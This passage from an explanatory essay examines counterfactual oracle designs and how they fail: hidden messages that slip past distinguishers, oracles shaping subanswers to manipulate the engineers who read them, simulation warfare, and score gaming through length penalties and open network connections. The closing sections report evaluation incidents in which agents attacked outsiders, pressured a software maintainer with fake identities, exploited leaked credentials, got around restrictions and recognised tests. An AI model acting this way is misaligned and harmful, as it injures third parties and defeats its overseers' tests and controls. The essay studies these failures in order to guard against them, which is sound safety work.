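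That is encouraging, but the models had learned from example proposals, whereas a counterfactual oracle would be rewarded for the judge's rating. Dai warned in the winning entry that the oracle might produce output that attacks the similarity model, and that people might then have to fall back on a simpler measure. This attack is harder than one against an ordinary AI grader, because the judge can compare the answer with the engineers' text. But the judge still has to read the oracle's text, and the simpler measures miss the sign.

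Another option is to train a second system, called a distinguisher, to tell the oracle's texts from human ones, and to reward the oracle for fooling it. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes that a distinguisher can catch some failures that are otherwise hard to spot. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the solutions. But if people produce photographs of cat drawings, the imitator could hide messages in similar photographs, and a distinguisher that can't find the messages will pass the photographs as human. An oracle could do the same in a specification, which has plenty of room for hidden messages.

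### Why the average of good designs can fail

Squared distance causes trouble even if the oracle is honest and nobody can attack the scorer. Suppose a program turns each text into a list of numbers, and let m be the average of the lists for all the texts the engineers might write. Then

E(‖H − o‖² | E) = E(‖H − m‖² | E) + ‖m − o‖²

The first term doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is the average, m. The average is a sensible forecast of a company's profit, but it may be useless as a design. If the engineers are equally likely to steer a warehouse robot 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right around a pillar, either correct answer has an expected squared error of 1,800, while steering straight into the pillar has an expected squared error of only 900.

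The same thing can happen when the answer has to be a real program. Suppose an agent's score passes through three steps, each of which either keeps its sign or flips it. The engineers will write one of three programs, each with probability 1/3, and each program flips the sign at a different pair of steps. Two flips cancel, so all three programs are correct. With 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, the programs are (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). An oracle that submits one of these has an expected squared distance of 4/3, because it matches the engineers' program a third of the time and otherwise differs from it in two places. An oracle that submits (1,1,1) differs from each of the three in only one place, so its expected distance is 1, the lowest of any program. But three flips reverse the sign, so the agent it describes does the opposite of what the engineers wanted.

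### Forecasting a distribution over texts

Asking the oracle for probabilities instead of a single text fixes this problem. The oracle outputs a distribution P over everything the engineers might write, and once they have written h, the machine gives the oracle a score of log P(h). Under this logarithmic scoring rule, the oracle's expected score is highest when it reports its actual probability estimates. If people get to use the answer, they draw one text from P at random. An oracle that reports its actual estimates gives each of the three programs above a probability of 1/3 and scores −1.10. One that puts 90% on the program with three flips and splits the rest evenly scores −3.40.

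The scorer takes the engineers' text and looks up the probability that the oracle assigned to it. Because the scorer no longer judges a text composed by the oracle, the oracle can't sway it with a persuasive comment or a hidden message in the code. Arbital lists the absence of hidden messages as the method's main advantage. The scorer does have to check that the probabilities add up to 1, or the oracle could assign probability 1 to every text.

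Developers already train language models with this score, by adding up the log probability of each successive piece of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should use an equivalent measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The OpenAI figures published with that essay show how well 13 models predict a fixed set of unseen text from the company's codebase, a task fairly close to predicting what expert engineers will write. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the average loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Oracles that predict expert code well therefore look much more realistic than they did in 2019.

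A single wrong sign is still a problem. Suppose the engineers would always write a minus and the oracle gives the plus a probability of 99%. It loses 4.6 points in each erased episode, which is enough to deter an oracle that only maximizes its score. But a specification of 1,000 words with an average loss of 0.3 per word already loses 300 points, so an imperfectly trained oracle might not learn to avoid losing another 4.6. Extra weight on the most important lines might fix this. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* points out that the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, so the firm could score the line that sets the agent's objective a second time, with 100 times the weight, and honest forecasts would still do best. However, somebody would have to know in advance which lines matter, and the same article says it is unclear how safe it is to match people more closely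 in some respects than in others.

The score is also hard to interpret, because a total of −300 might be excellent for one brief and terrible for another. And an oracle that can write like the engineers might not be able to efficiently calculate the probability of a given text.

### As good as the team, and no better

A commenter in the contest thread explained the method using an essay on the importance of coffee to the US economy. If nobody sees the oracle's essay, an expert writes one, and the oracle's score depends on how similar the two are. The commenter added that this "only gives you human levels of performance". This is a serious limit for agent specifications. If 30% of the engineers' designs would contain a certain security hole, 30% of the firms that use a perfect forecaster will get a design with that hole. Even if the oracle could produce a better design, giving that design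 any probability would lower its score, because the probability would have to come from designs the engineers might write. The people who most want help designing a safe agent are presumably those whose own engineers can't design one.

Human work is still valuable if it arrives faster and in larger amounts. At an erasure rate of 1%, people get 99 predicted designs for every one that a team writes, each in perhaps a few minutes instead of three months. The firm can also afford a much better team than it would normally hire, since the team rarely has to work. One contestant wanted the oracle to predict what people would conclude after thinking about a problem for a decade. That would need a ten-year episode, which is probably too slow for training, but a year's work by twenty specialists seems feasible. Dai's entry about forum posts gains further by having the oracle predict only the best posts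 from a whole community. A firm could likewise commission ten teams, have judges choose the best specification, and score the oracle against that one. The judges would read only the teams' work, so the independence condition would still hold.

The predicted design can still be no better than the experts' own work, but Arbital describes this limit as partly an advantage, because the predictor never needs superhuman ability. With a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the experts would have made anyway.

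### When the imitation is inexact

A wrong prediction can be worse than anything the people being predicted would have done. Christiano's grant application, published in Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), listed harm from predicting the operator incorrectly as one of two problems to solve. Arbital's *Against mimicry* gives an example. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the rest of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. Similarly, an oracle that can reproduce the engineers' bad designs but not their best ones has an incentive to produce bad designs.

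Dai raised a related worry, that an approximate prediction of a person might be a human-like agent with non-human values. Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a system trained to imitate human decisions will probably learn some version of the planning process behind them, and so may start to plan for itself.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger's argument and five others. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of one, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They also consider the fear that a predictor might contain a goal-directed part that seizes resources to make better predictions. They reply that such a part would only ever have observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs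 to, so the simplest model of its situation leaves out any effect on the outside world and gives it no reason to look for one. Cohen and Hutter make a good case that the imitator is unlikely to take over the world, but their case applies less well to the agents the imitator designs. Unlike a world takeover, a specification with one wrong sign looks almost exactly like human work, and the agent built from it isn't an imitation of anybody.

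### A hostile author

The scheme assumes that the engineers write the text. One contestant pointed out that in an erased episode, a hostile AI might arise before the deadline, take over, and write the text itself. An accurate oracle would then predict the hostile AI's text. In the far more common episodes without an erasure, people would read that text, and it might persuade them to build the same AI earlier. If several oracles have overlapping forecasting periods, the message could travel back through them from decades ahead. Dai noted that this requires the hostile AI to give something up in its own world to benefit a world where the erasure never happened, which not every AI would do.

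Contestants suggested several precautions. Dai would replace the public forum with a private one inside a safety research team, and a firm could isolate its engineers in the same way, though that won't help against an AI that has already taken over. Shorter forecasting periods would leave less time for such an AI to appear. To stop oracles passing messages to each other, people could suspend all use of oracles after each erasure until the forecast period ends, with insurance to compensate customers. A firm that submits one design brief a day at an erasure rate of 1% would have an erasure after every 100 days of use on average, and with a three-month deadline it would spend almost half its time waiting. At a rate of 0.1% it would wait only about 8% of the time, but it would collect a tenth as many scored answers from the same number of briefs.

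Another entrant proposed that people never read a predicted text. They would draw 100 texts from the oracle's distribution, assume that hostile authors had written ten of them, and ask only questions whose answers ten texts could barely change. Dai objected that this would rule out many desirable uses, including all of Dai's own entries. It would also rule out commissioned designs, since nobody can build an agent from a specification without using the text.

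## Letting the experts consult the oracle

An oracle that forecasts a team's specification can do no better than the team. Evan Hubinger's entry in *Contest* tries to raise that limit by giving the team a better tool, the oracle itself. After an erasure, a person still answers the question, but may put other questions to the oracle along the way. A machine then compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one. Write M(Q) for the oracle's answer to question Q, and H(Q|M) for the answer a person gives with the oracle's help. The person may ask the oracle anything except Q itself. With d for the distance between two texts, the oracle's loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

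L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

A subquestion can have an erasure of its own, and the same rule then applies: another person answers it, again with the oracle's help.

The entry is a form of iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by Paul Christiano. A person answers questions with help from an AI, and developers train the AI to give the same answers alone. The improved AI then helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counted iterated amplification among the major contenders.

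### A delivery scheduler, two levels down

Suppose a firm wants an agent that schedules deliveries for 30 vans, and an erasure hides the oracle's specification. An engineer has one day to write a replacement. The engineer asks the oracle three subquestions: what makes a schedule good, which decisions the agent must leave to a dispatcher, and what the agent should do when a van breaks down. The answers usually come back within minutes, and the engineer builds them into the specification.

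The oracle can answer the first subquestion well because it has learned from earlier erasures of similar ones. In one of those erasures, a second engineer spent a day on what makes a schedule good and asked the oracle three smaller questions about costs. The oracle put the cost of a late parcel at $4, a missed one at $15 and an hour of overtime at $30, and the second engineer combined these figures into a formula for the agent to minimise.

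The specification at the top therefore draws on 13 days of engineering work, one for each of the 1 + 3 + 9 questions, although the first engineer worked for only one day. At an erasure rate of 1%, each engineer's three subquestions bring in 0.03 further engineers on average, so the firm pays for about 1.03 days of work per erased specification, however deep the tree goes. With four levels below the top, the oracle would forecast the result of 121 days of work, and with ten levels, 88,573. In the limit, it would answer as a vast organisation of engineers would, each with a day to work and assistants to ask. Researchers call this imaginary organisation HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger has since argued that it makes a good target because it consists of people, so other people can reason about what it would do.

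Hubinger said in the entry that the scheme doesn't work, because nothing guarantees that training will produce an oracle that pursues this loss. But if training did produce such an oracle, Hubinger thought the loss had a pretty good chance of being the right one to pursue.

### When people read answers before the scoring

A counterfactual oracle is safe because nobody reads its answers in the episodes in which they are scored. In Hubinger's scheme, however, the engineer reads the oracle's answers to the subquestions in the same episode in which the machine scores the oracle's answer to the main question. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the subquestions to make the engineer's text easier to predict.

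Suppose that distances run from 0 to 1. After an honest answer about what makes a schedule good, the engineer might write any of several designs, and the oracle's forecast misses by 0.30 on average. After an answer urging the engineer to copy a standard template unchanged, the forecast misses by only 0.05, which reduces the oracle's loss on the main question by about 0.25. The template answer is also further from what a second engineer would have said, perhaps by 0.20, but the machine checks this only if the subquestion also has an erasure, so the expected added loss is 0.002. An oracle that adds up its losses across the whole tree will therefore push the template, while one that considers only the current question has no reason to, because the 0.002 is the only effect on its loss.

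Christiano replied that the oracle is supposed to be the second kind, which answers each question only to do well on that question. People could just as well send the subquestions to other oracles. He argued that if the oracle does try to do well on more than the current question, all counterfactual oracles have a problem, with or without subquestions.

Dai thought this reasonable but still saw a difference between nested questions and questions asked one after another. The top oracle might use what Dai called simulation warfare, which roughly means simulating the oracle below so that it can't tell whether it is in a simulation and gives the answer the simulator wants. Christiano answered that oracles working in sequence could do the same, since one that hadn't yet seen its question could pressure earlier ones to arrange an easy question. Dai responded that this stops if each oracle looks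 at its question first and cares only about that one. In the nested scheme, manipulation still helps the top oracle, because shaping a subanswer makes the question it already has easier.

Dai also gave a less exotic version, in which an oracle cares about doing well on a fixed range of questions. When the questions are asked in sequence, the oracle can change which ones it gets but not how well it does on any given one, whereas when they are nested, it can do better on them. Christiano pointed out that an answer to one question can also change the correct answer to the next. Dai had assumed that each question would come with a full record of the earlier ones, and conceded that an oracle that escaped its container could falsify the record.

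Christiano called the exercise "a doomed game" and preferred to ask which systems training would select. Developers would normally collect data from erased episodes and keep the model that best predicts them. By then the engineers have read their subanswers from an earlier version of the oracle. A candidate model can't change what they read, so a tendency to shape answers wouldn't help it get selected. Over many rounds the process would still converge on answers that confirm each other, but Christiano asked why that would be bad. Armstrong later awarded Christiano $50 of the contest money for the critique.

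Another commenter had described a very bad case, in which the oracle answers every query with a convincing argument that the reader should return this same argument. The engineer would repeat the argument and the hidden answer would contain it too, so the distance between them would be zero. This could happen even if the oracle considers only its current question, because once all the subanswers contain the argument, it is also the most accurate forecast of what the engineer will write.

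The defence starts with the engineers at the bottom of the tree, who ask no subquestions. They never see the argument, so the oracle has to forecast honest answers from them. Engineers one level up then read honest answers and give honest answers themselves, and so on up the tree. This fails if people can always ask one more subquestion, since the tree then has no bottom. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and several co-authors, similarly concludes that the process should in theory have only one stable outcome if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the one above it. In practice, people may not manage to divide questions so strictly, and the early oracles' guesses could then determine which outcome the process reaches.

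### Paying only when every question is erased

Hubinger's first fix was to reward the oracle only when all the subquestions have erasures too. Nobody then reads any of the oracle's answers in a rewarded episode, so Dai's objection no longer applies.

However, erasures would almost never occur on every question at once. Three subquestions per question and four levels below the top make 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. At an erasure rate of 1%, the probability that all of them have an erasure is 0.01¹²¹, or 10⁻²⁴². Even at a rate of 90%, which would make the oracle nearly useless for getting answers, it would happen about once in 344,000 attempts. Hubinger admitted that an oracle that needs training data would almost never get any, but added that anyone relying on training to produce a counterfactual oracle already had a problem, because most systems that learn to pursue a goal would learn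 one that extends beyond the erased episodes.

Hubinger suggested approximations, such as raising the erasure rate with each subquestion or increasing the reward exponentially with the depth of the erasure, so that complete erasure accounts for most of the expected reward. In the tree of 121 questions, the reward for complete erasure would have to be about 10²⁴⁰ times the reward for erasing only the top question.

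Dai's reply raised a more fundamental problem than the odds. If every question has an erasure, people have to answer every question themselves. A firm could just about manage 121 days of engineering, but not 88,573, and an oracle can't usefully predict the result of work that people would run out of resources to do. Where the firm can do the work, the oracle only predicts what a larger team would write unaided. Dai asked what amplification was adding, since people could think for a while and write down their conclusions. Hubinger agreed this was a good point and tried a different approach.

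### A loss that sums to zero

The next proposal accepts that people read the subanswers and tries to make cooperation across the tree worthless. Let n be the number of questions in the tree that have an erasure, and let d_Q be the distance between the person's answer and the oracle's answer on question Q. The new loss is

L_Q = d_Q − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ d_Q′

where the sum runs over the other erased questions Q′. Each answer is thus scored against the average of the rest. If three questions have distances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their losses are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. The losses add up to zero whatever the distances are, so if the three answers somehow cooperated to bring every distance down to 0.05, their total loss would be no lower than before.

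Hubinger was unsure that this worked, because the sum leaves out questions without an erasure, which are the ones the engineer uses the oracle to answer. The problem is serious at low erasure rates. With a 1% erasure rate, when the specification has an erasure, there is a 97% chance (0.99³) that none of its three subquestions does. In those cases n is 1, and the formula divides by zero.

Hubinger also conceded a more basic weakness. Gradient descent adjusts the oracle's parameters according to how a small change in them would alter the loss. The distances for the other questions come from a separate copy of the oracle, so they are fixed numbers by the time the oracle's answer to Q is scored. If a small adjustment lowers d_Q from 0.30 to 0.29, it lowers L_Q from 0.15 to 0.14, an equal improvement. Subtracting the average changes the loss but not its slope:

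∇L_Q = ∇d_Q

Training on the zero-sum loss therefore takes the same steps as training on the original loss and produces the same oracle. The subtraction could matter only to a system that already pursued the loss exactly as written, and Hubinger acknowledged that nobody could count on producing such a system. Dai noted that ordinary iterated amplification has a further safeguard: the overseer of each round looks inside the model and penalises it for pursuing unintended goals. But Dai couldn't see how this would work in the early rounds, when the overseers are not very smart.

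### An oracle that ignores its effect on people

Later work looked for a kind of oracle that wouldn't shape its subanswers. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and Mark Xu considered an imitator that cares only about the present step, and so never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that a short time horizon is not enough, partly because a system may be unsure which step it is at. The paper instead proposes a decision rule under which the system assumes that its choice has no effect on the decisions of any other agent or on its own later ones.

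One of the test problems closely resembles Dai's objection. A system imitates a person over many rounds, and the last round is worth more than all the others. If the system gets every earlier round wrong, the person copies it in the last one. A system that reasons normally about causes will therefore get the earlier rounds wrong on purpose. One that follows the new rule imitates correctly throughout, because it assumes that its early answers can't influence the person. An oracle that followed this rule would treat the engineer's specification as already settled, and would have no reason to push the template.

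This protection makes the system much less useful for most other purposes. It can't even ask someone to open a door, because it treats the request as having no effect. The protection also depends on the system modelling people as agents. If it models an engineer as a mass of interacting parts, none of which is an agent, it can manipulate the engineer as freely as before. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes controlling which decision rule a predictor learns as extremely difficult.

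That paper also gives Hubinger's later view that amplification is "very tricky" to do with a predictive model. Amplification trains the model on its own outputs, which makes it more likely to predict an AI's writing instead of a person's. If the model is given a year's worth of research that seems to have appeared overnight, it may reasonably infer that a powerful AI wrote it, and continue as that AI would. This is less of a problem for the contest entry, where a real engineer writes the target text, but the more the engineer borrows from the oracle, the more the oracle is predicting an AI. The paper is pessimistic overall, though it finds it conceivable that amplification could work. A model that predicts where the training will end up may only get there sooner, which is no worse than running the training. But if a model at any stage predicts a hostile AI posing as part of the process, every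 model that predicts the outcome will copy the error.

Christiano also had doubts about training by imitation, and Dai later summarised them from their correspondence. Once the engineer and the oracle together can write things that the oracle alone is too weak to reproduce, its closest copy may be a bad one, unless the distance measure is rather sophisticated.

### A committee in place of a design

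Dai's entry "Superintelligent Agents" avoids the specification. The oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine carries out the recommendation. If there is an erasure, the real committee meets and decides, and the machine compares the committee's decision with the oracle's hidden prediction. The oracle then predicts the next recommendation, and so on. The result behaves like an agent, but nobody has written a design for it that could be scored.

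The committee can also recommend asking the oracle more questions. For the delivery firm, it might propose five ways to reroute the vans after a breakdown and have the oracle predict the consequences of each. After an erasure on one of these questions, the firm carries out that proposal, and the committee records what happened or gives it a numerical score. The oracle then predicts which proposal the committee would choose if it had seen all five predictions. Dai pointed out that this amounts to a kind of quantilizer, a proposed type of agent that picks from the better actions people might plausibly take instead of searching every possible action for the highest score. The committee could also run Hubinger's amplification scheme, if it works.

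Scoring becomes much easier, because whether the committee chose the third route is a matter of fact. The scores also reflect how the agent behaves in use, since the erasures fall on a random sample of its real decisions. If the firm makes 200 scheduling decisions a day and the erasure rate is 1%, the committee decides two of them itself on average.

The firm, however, has no document that an engineer could inspect or test before release, or that it could sell to another firm, and it can never dismiss the committee. With five proposals per decision and an erasure rate of 1%, in about 5% of decisions the firm will carry out at least one proposal that nobody has chosen, so the committee can only propose things that it would be willing to see happen. The agent's judgement is no better than the committee's, although the committee can use the oracle's predictions.

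Random scoring also can't be relied on to stop a single disastrous act. If the oracle predicts that the committee would send the firm's money to a stranger, the machine has a 99% chance of sending the money before anyone looks. Dai compared the entry with one in which people read a predicted message from their future selves, and noted that the committee agent acts faster because it has no real person in the loop.

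Dai's objection to nested questions also applies, in a milder form, to Dai's own entry. After an erasure on the final choice, the committee reads the oracle's five predictions before it decides, so a slanted prediction could make its choice easier to forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns of this whenever people feed a model's answers back into it one after another. Even a predictor that cares only about the present question might slant its answers if it is unsure which question in the chain it is answering or is willing to cooperate with other copies of itself. The committee agent also acts, so an oracle that cared about its later scores could go further and cancel half the routes, because it is easier to predict what a committee will do with 15 vans than with 30.

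Ten days after the contest closed, Dai wrote that Armstrong's paper seemed wrong or misleading in calling its two oracle designs safe and useful. Dai's worry that an approximate prediction of a person might have non-human values is more pressing in the committee scheme, where a machine acts on such a prediction 99 times out of 100.

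## Running the design in an automatic test

Dai's committee never writes a design down, but in James Giammona's entry in *Contest*, the oracle writes one, a program that plays a game. After an erasure, a machine runs the program against an opponent that people specified beforehand. The oracle receives 1 if its program wins more than half of the games and 0 otherwise. No human team has to write a program for comparison, so the oracle's program could be better than any that a team would have produced.

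### A program that has to win

The method needs a game that a computer can play quickly, because luck distorts the result of a short match. A program whose true win rate is 48% would still win more than half of a 100-game match about 31% of the time. Over 1,000 games, that falls to about 10%. The threshold also gives the oracle little reason to far exceed it, because in a long match a program that wins 60% of its games earns a score of 1 almost as reliably as one that wins them all. Giammona suggested instead using an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, which would reward every improvement.

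A predictable opponent causes a worse problem. Suppose the opponent is a chess program that always makes the same move in the same position. The oracle can then submit a program that just replays the moves of two won games, one for each colour. The submitted program wins every game of the match, but it can't play chess. Giammona allowed for a group of opponents, which makes the trick harder, and opponents that vary their moves at random would make it nearly useless.

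The entry also suggests testing a program on a suite of games, where it has to beat the best existing approach in every one. The machine can check all the games or pick one at random. Suppose there are 20 games and a program succeeds in 19. If the machine checks them all, the oracle scores 0. If it picks one, the oracle has a 95% chance of scoring 1, and the test needs a twentieth of the computing. Giammona hoped that such a suite might indirectly reveal principles for building generally competent agents, which would be worth far more than a chess program.

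### Programs scored on hidden records

In another contestant's entry, the oracle writes a program that reads a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates how long the mouse will live. In the entry's scenario, researchers treated 100 mice for various cancers five years ago and recorded how long each one lived. After an erasure, a machine gives the program descriptions of these mice and compares its estimates with the records.

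In the next entry, the same contestant asks for a program that predicts how well a machine learning system will do after a month of training. The program receives the training data and the system's code, and has one minute to answer. The machine compares the program's answer with the result of a real month-long run. A good program would save researchers a month of computing whenever it led them to drop a bad idea.

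In a related entry, the oracle must produce a program that exactly reproduces a given string of data. The oracle gets a large penalty if the program fails or takes too long. Otherwise, its reward is inversely proportional to the program's length. The entrant thought a counterfactual oracle could tackle any optimisation problem whose answers a computer can evaluate, such as protein folding.

In the mouse example, the records have to stay hidden from both the oracle and its program. An oracle that had seen them could submit a table of the 100 lifetimes, which would score perfectly but wouldn't help predict the lifetime of any other mouse.

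### Why the program has to be short

In the mouse entry and the training entry, shorter programs score higher. The contestant added this rule to the mouse entry to stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. An oracle that can write an excellent program for judging mice is presumably even better at judging them directly, so the most accurate program it could submit may be that copy. People would then run the copy on new mice, with no erasures, and read all its output.

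One way to write such a score is

R = I_E · [−(1/100) · Σ (Fᵢ − o(xᵢ))² − λ · ℓ(o)]

Here xᵢ is the description of mouse i, Fᵢ is the number of months it lived, and o(xᵢ) is the program's estimate. The length of the program in kilobytes is ℓ(o), and λ is the penalty per kilobyte. Suppose the oracle takes up 500 gigabytes and is choosing between four programs:

| Program | Average squared error | Length (KB) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.001 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 10 |
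|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every mouse | 36 | 0.1 | −36 | −36.00 | −36.01 | −37 |
| Short formula | 9 | 4 | −9 | −9.00 | −9.40 | −49 |
| Detailed model | 8 | 60 | −8 | −8.06 | −14 | −608 |
| Copy of the oracle | 4 | 500 million | −4 | −500,004 | about −50 million | about −5 billion |

With no penalty, the oracle submits a copy of itself. A penalty of 0.001 makes the detailed model the best answer, and a penalty of 0.1 favours the short formula. At 10, the best answer is a useless program that gives every mouse the same estimate. People therefore have to choose the penalty, λ, with some care, but even one hundred-millionth of a point per kilobyte would exclude the copy, because it is so much larger than the other programs.

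However, the penalty counts only what the program contains. A 0.3-kilobyte program that sends each description over a network to the oracle and returns the oracle's reply would score −4.03 with λ at 0.1, beating everything in the table. The test machine must therefore have no network connection, and the length must include any outside software that the program uses. A few lines of code could also train a large model as soon as they run, but the one-minute limit in the training entry would stop most programs like that.

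A length penalty also affects behaviour that the test never triggers. Of the two invoice agents that behave identically in every erased episode, one steals money once it controls a real bank account. If it needs extra code to recognise the account, the honest agent scores higher. But safeguards add length too. If an agent has a rule to ask a person before paying more than $10,000, and no test invoice is that large, the oracle scores higher by leaving the rule out. Harmful behaviour doesn't always need extra code either, since an agent that pursues one number by any means may be shorter than one with a list of exceptions.

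### When the scorer runs the answer

A machine can compute all of these scores without anybody reading the answer. Independence is harder to achieve, and the entries differ on it. The mice died before anyone asked the question, so nothing the program does can change the records. The program is in effect 100 forecasts in one formula, and scoring it is about as safe as scoring a forecast, provided that it can only return a number. The same is true of the training entry if the month-long run happens on a separate machine.

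A game-playing program earns its score through its own moves, so independence fails, but the damage is limited to the game if the program can't affect anything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model shows why that condition matters. They deliberately assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, with at least one possible answer that would lead to its release and earn it the maximum reward. Erasure normally removes the oracle's incentive to give that answer. But if the scorer runs the answer as code, the code can try to get out in an erased episode, which restores the incentive. A scorer that runs unknown programs is also much harder to protect than one that subtracts two numbers, which is one reason to have a machine check a proof about the code instead.

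One contestant proposed going further to debug powerful oracles, by giving the oracle the schematics of a second oracle and asking for an input that would make the second one misbehave. A machine would send the input to the second oracle through a cable and give the first oracle a reward of 1 if it worked and −1 if it didn't. But the test succeeds only when a powerful system misbehaves, so its safety depends on how well people have isolated that system.

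### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators already run capable agents in automatic tests, and some of those agents have acted on the outside world. *Incident Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a case from July 2026 in which the institute had seven AI models attack simulated computer networks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

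No agent broke out of the test environment. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its intended limits, although other agents misbehaved without that error. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Such links between agents would be especially harmful for a counterfactual oracle, whose episodes have to stay separate.

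In other cases, the people running the test thought they had isolated it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which a model's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found no others as severe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar mistake with OpenAI's models, which broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in their test.

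Some evidence also suggests that a seal can hold when people set it up properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox, an isolated software environment, in recent internal evaluations that used it. Models did exploit configuration errors, but they compromised nothing outside. Both organisations have since become more cautious about live access. The institute's cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This followed cases with minimal impact, described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations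 and internal use* (2026), in which its models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on others.

So far, then, the trouble has come mostly from people leaving tests open. That is good news for isolated machines, but it doesn't help much if people occasionally make mistakes, because even a rare leak can change the oracle's best answer. Suppose an honest invoice agent scores 0.9, and 1% of test machines have an accidental connection through which an agent could find the correct categories. An agent that sorts honestly but uses any such connection it finds has an expected score of

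0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.901

The oracle would submit the second agent, and the firm would release it into a world full of connections. A length penalty might cancel the agent's 0.001 advantage if looking for connections takes extra code, but it may not take any. Mythos 5 had no special instructions to attack outsiders, and UK AISI attributes its actions to persistence at the task. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

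### Agents that recognise a test

A complete simulation stops leaks, but an agent may notice that it is in one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which software made up the result of every command, so nothing reached a real network. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six exceeded 8%.

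But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. It might have behaved differently in a real challenge. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at spotting the test.

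An automatic score has the same weakness. Suppose an agent recognises the test in 89% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but causes damage in half of the other runs. The scorer will record damage in 5.5% of all runs. After release, when there is no test to recognise, the agent will cause damage in 50% of runs.

Agents also mistake real situations for simulations. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the situation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack,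 it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A scorer therefore can't replace the run with a few questions to the agent. An agent selected for its performance in simulations may also treat a real bank as another simulation.

More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Still, when UK AISI found that two Anthropic models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a system will behave after release is an open research problem. Tests would have to meet an even higher standard for an oracle that can study the scorer before it writes the agent.

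### The same score for different reasons

A test can be sealed and convincing but still measure the wrong thing. In the simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of 0%. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as steps it couldn't get to work. A scorer that counts attacks can't distinguish the two models, although GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles disappeared. The researchers could see the difference only by analysing the models' reasoning, which they couldn't independently verify.

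The challenges behind the real incidents have a similar flaw. They ask the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. A scorer that checks only the flag gives full marks whether the agent solves the exercise as intended or gets the flag by tricking a stranger. People can add a penalty for tricking strangers, but they must first think of it and find a way to detect it automatically. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before release found no misbehaviour this severe, partly because they never included a challenge that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

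An ordinary automated search tries thousands of designs on the same test and keeps the best, so some of the winner's score is luck. Hidden records at least protect against this error, because a counterfactual oracle submits one program before the test begins and can't try again. But if the scorer uses the same records after every erasure, training will gradually fit the oracle to them. Avoiding this by giving each of 100 scored programs a fresh set of 100 mice would take 10,000 mice.

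### Which agents a sealed test covers

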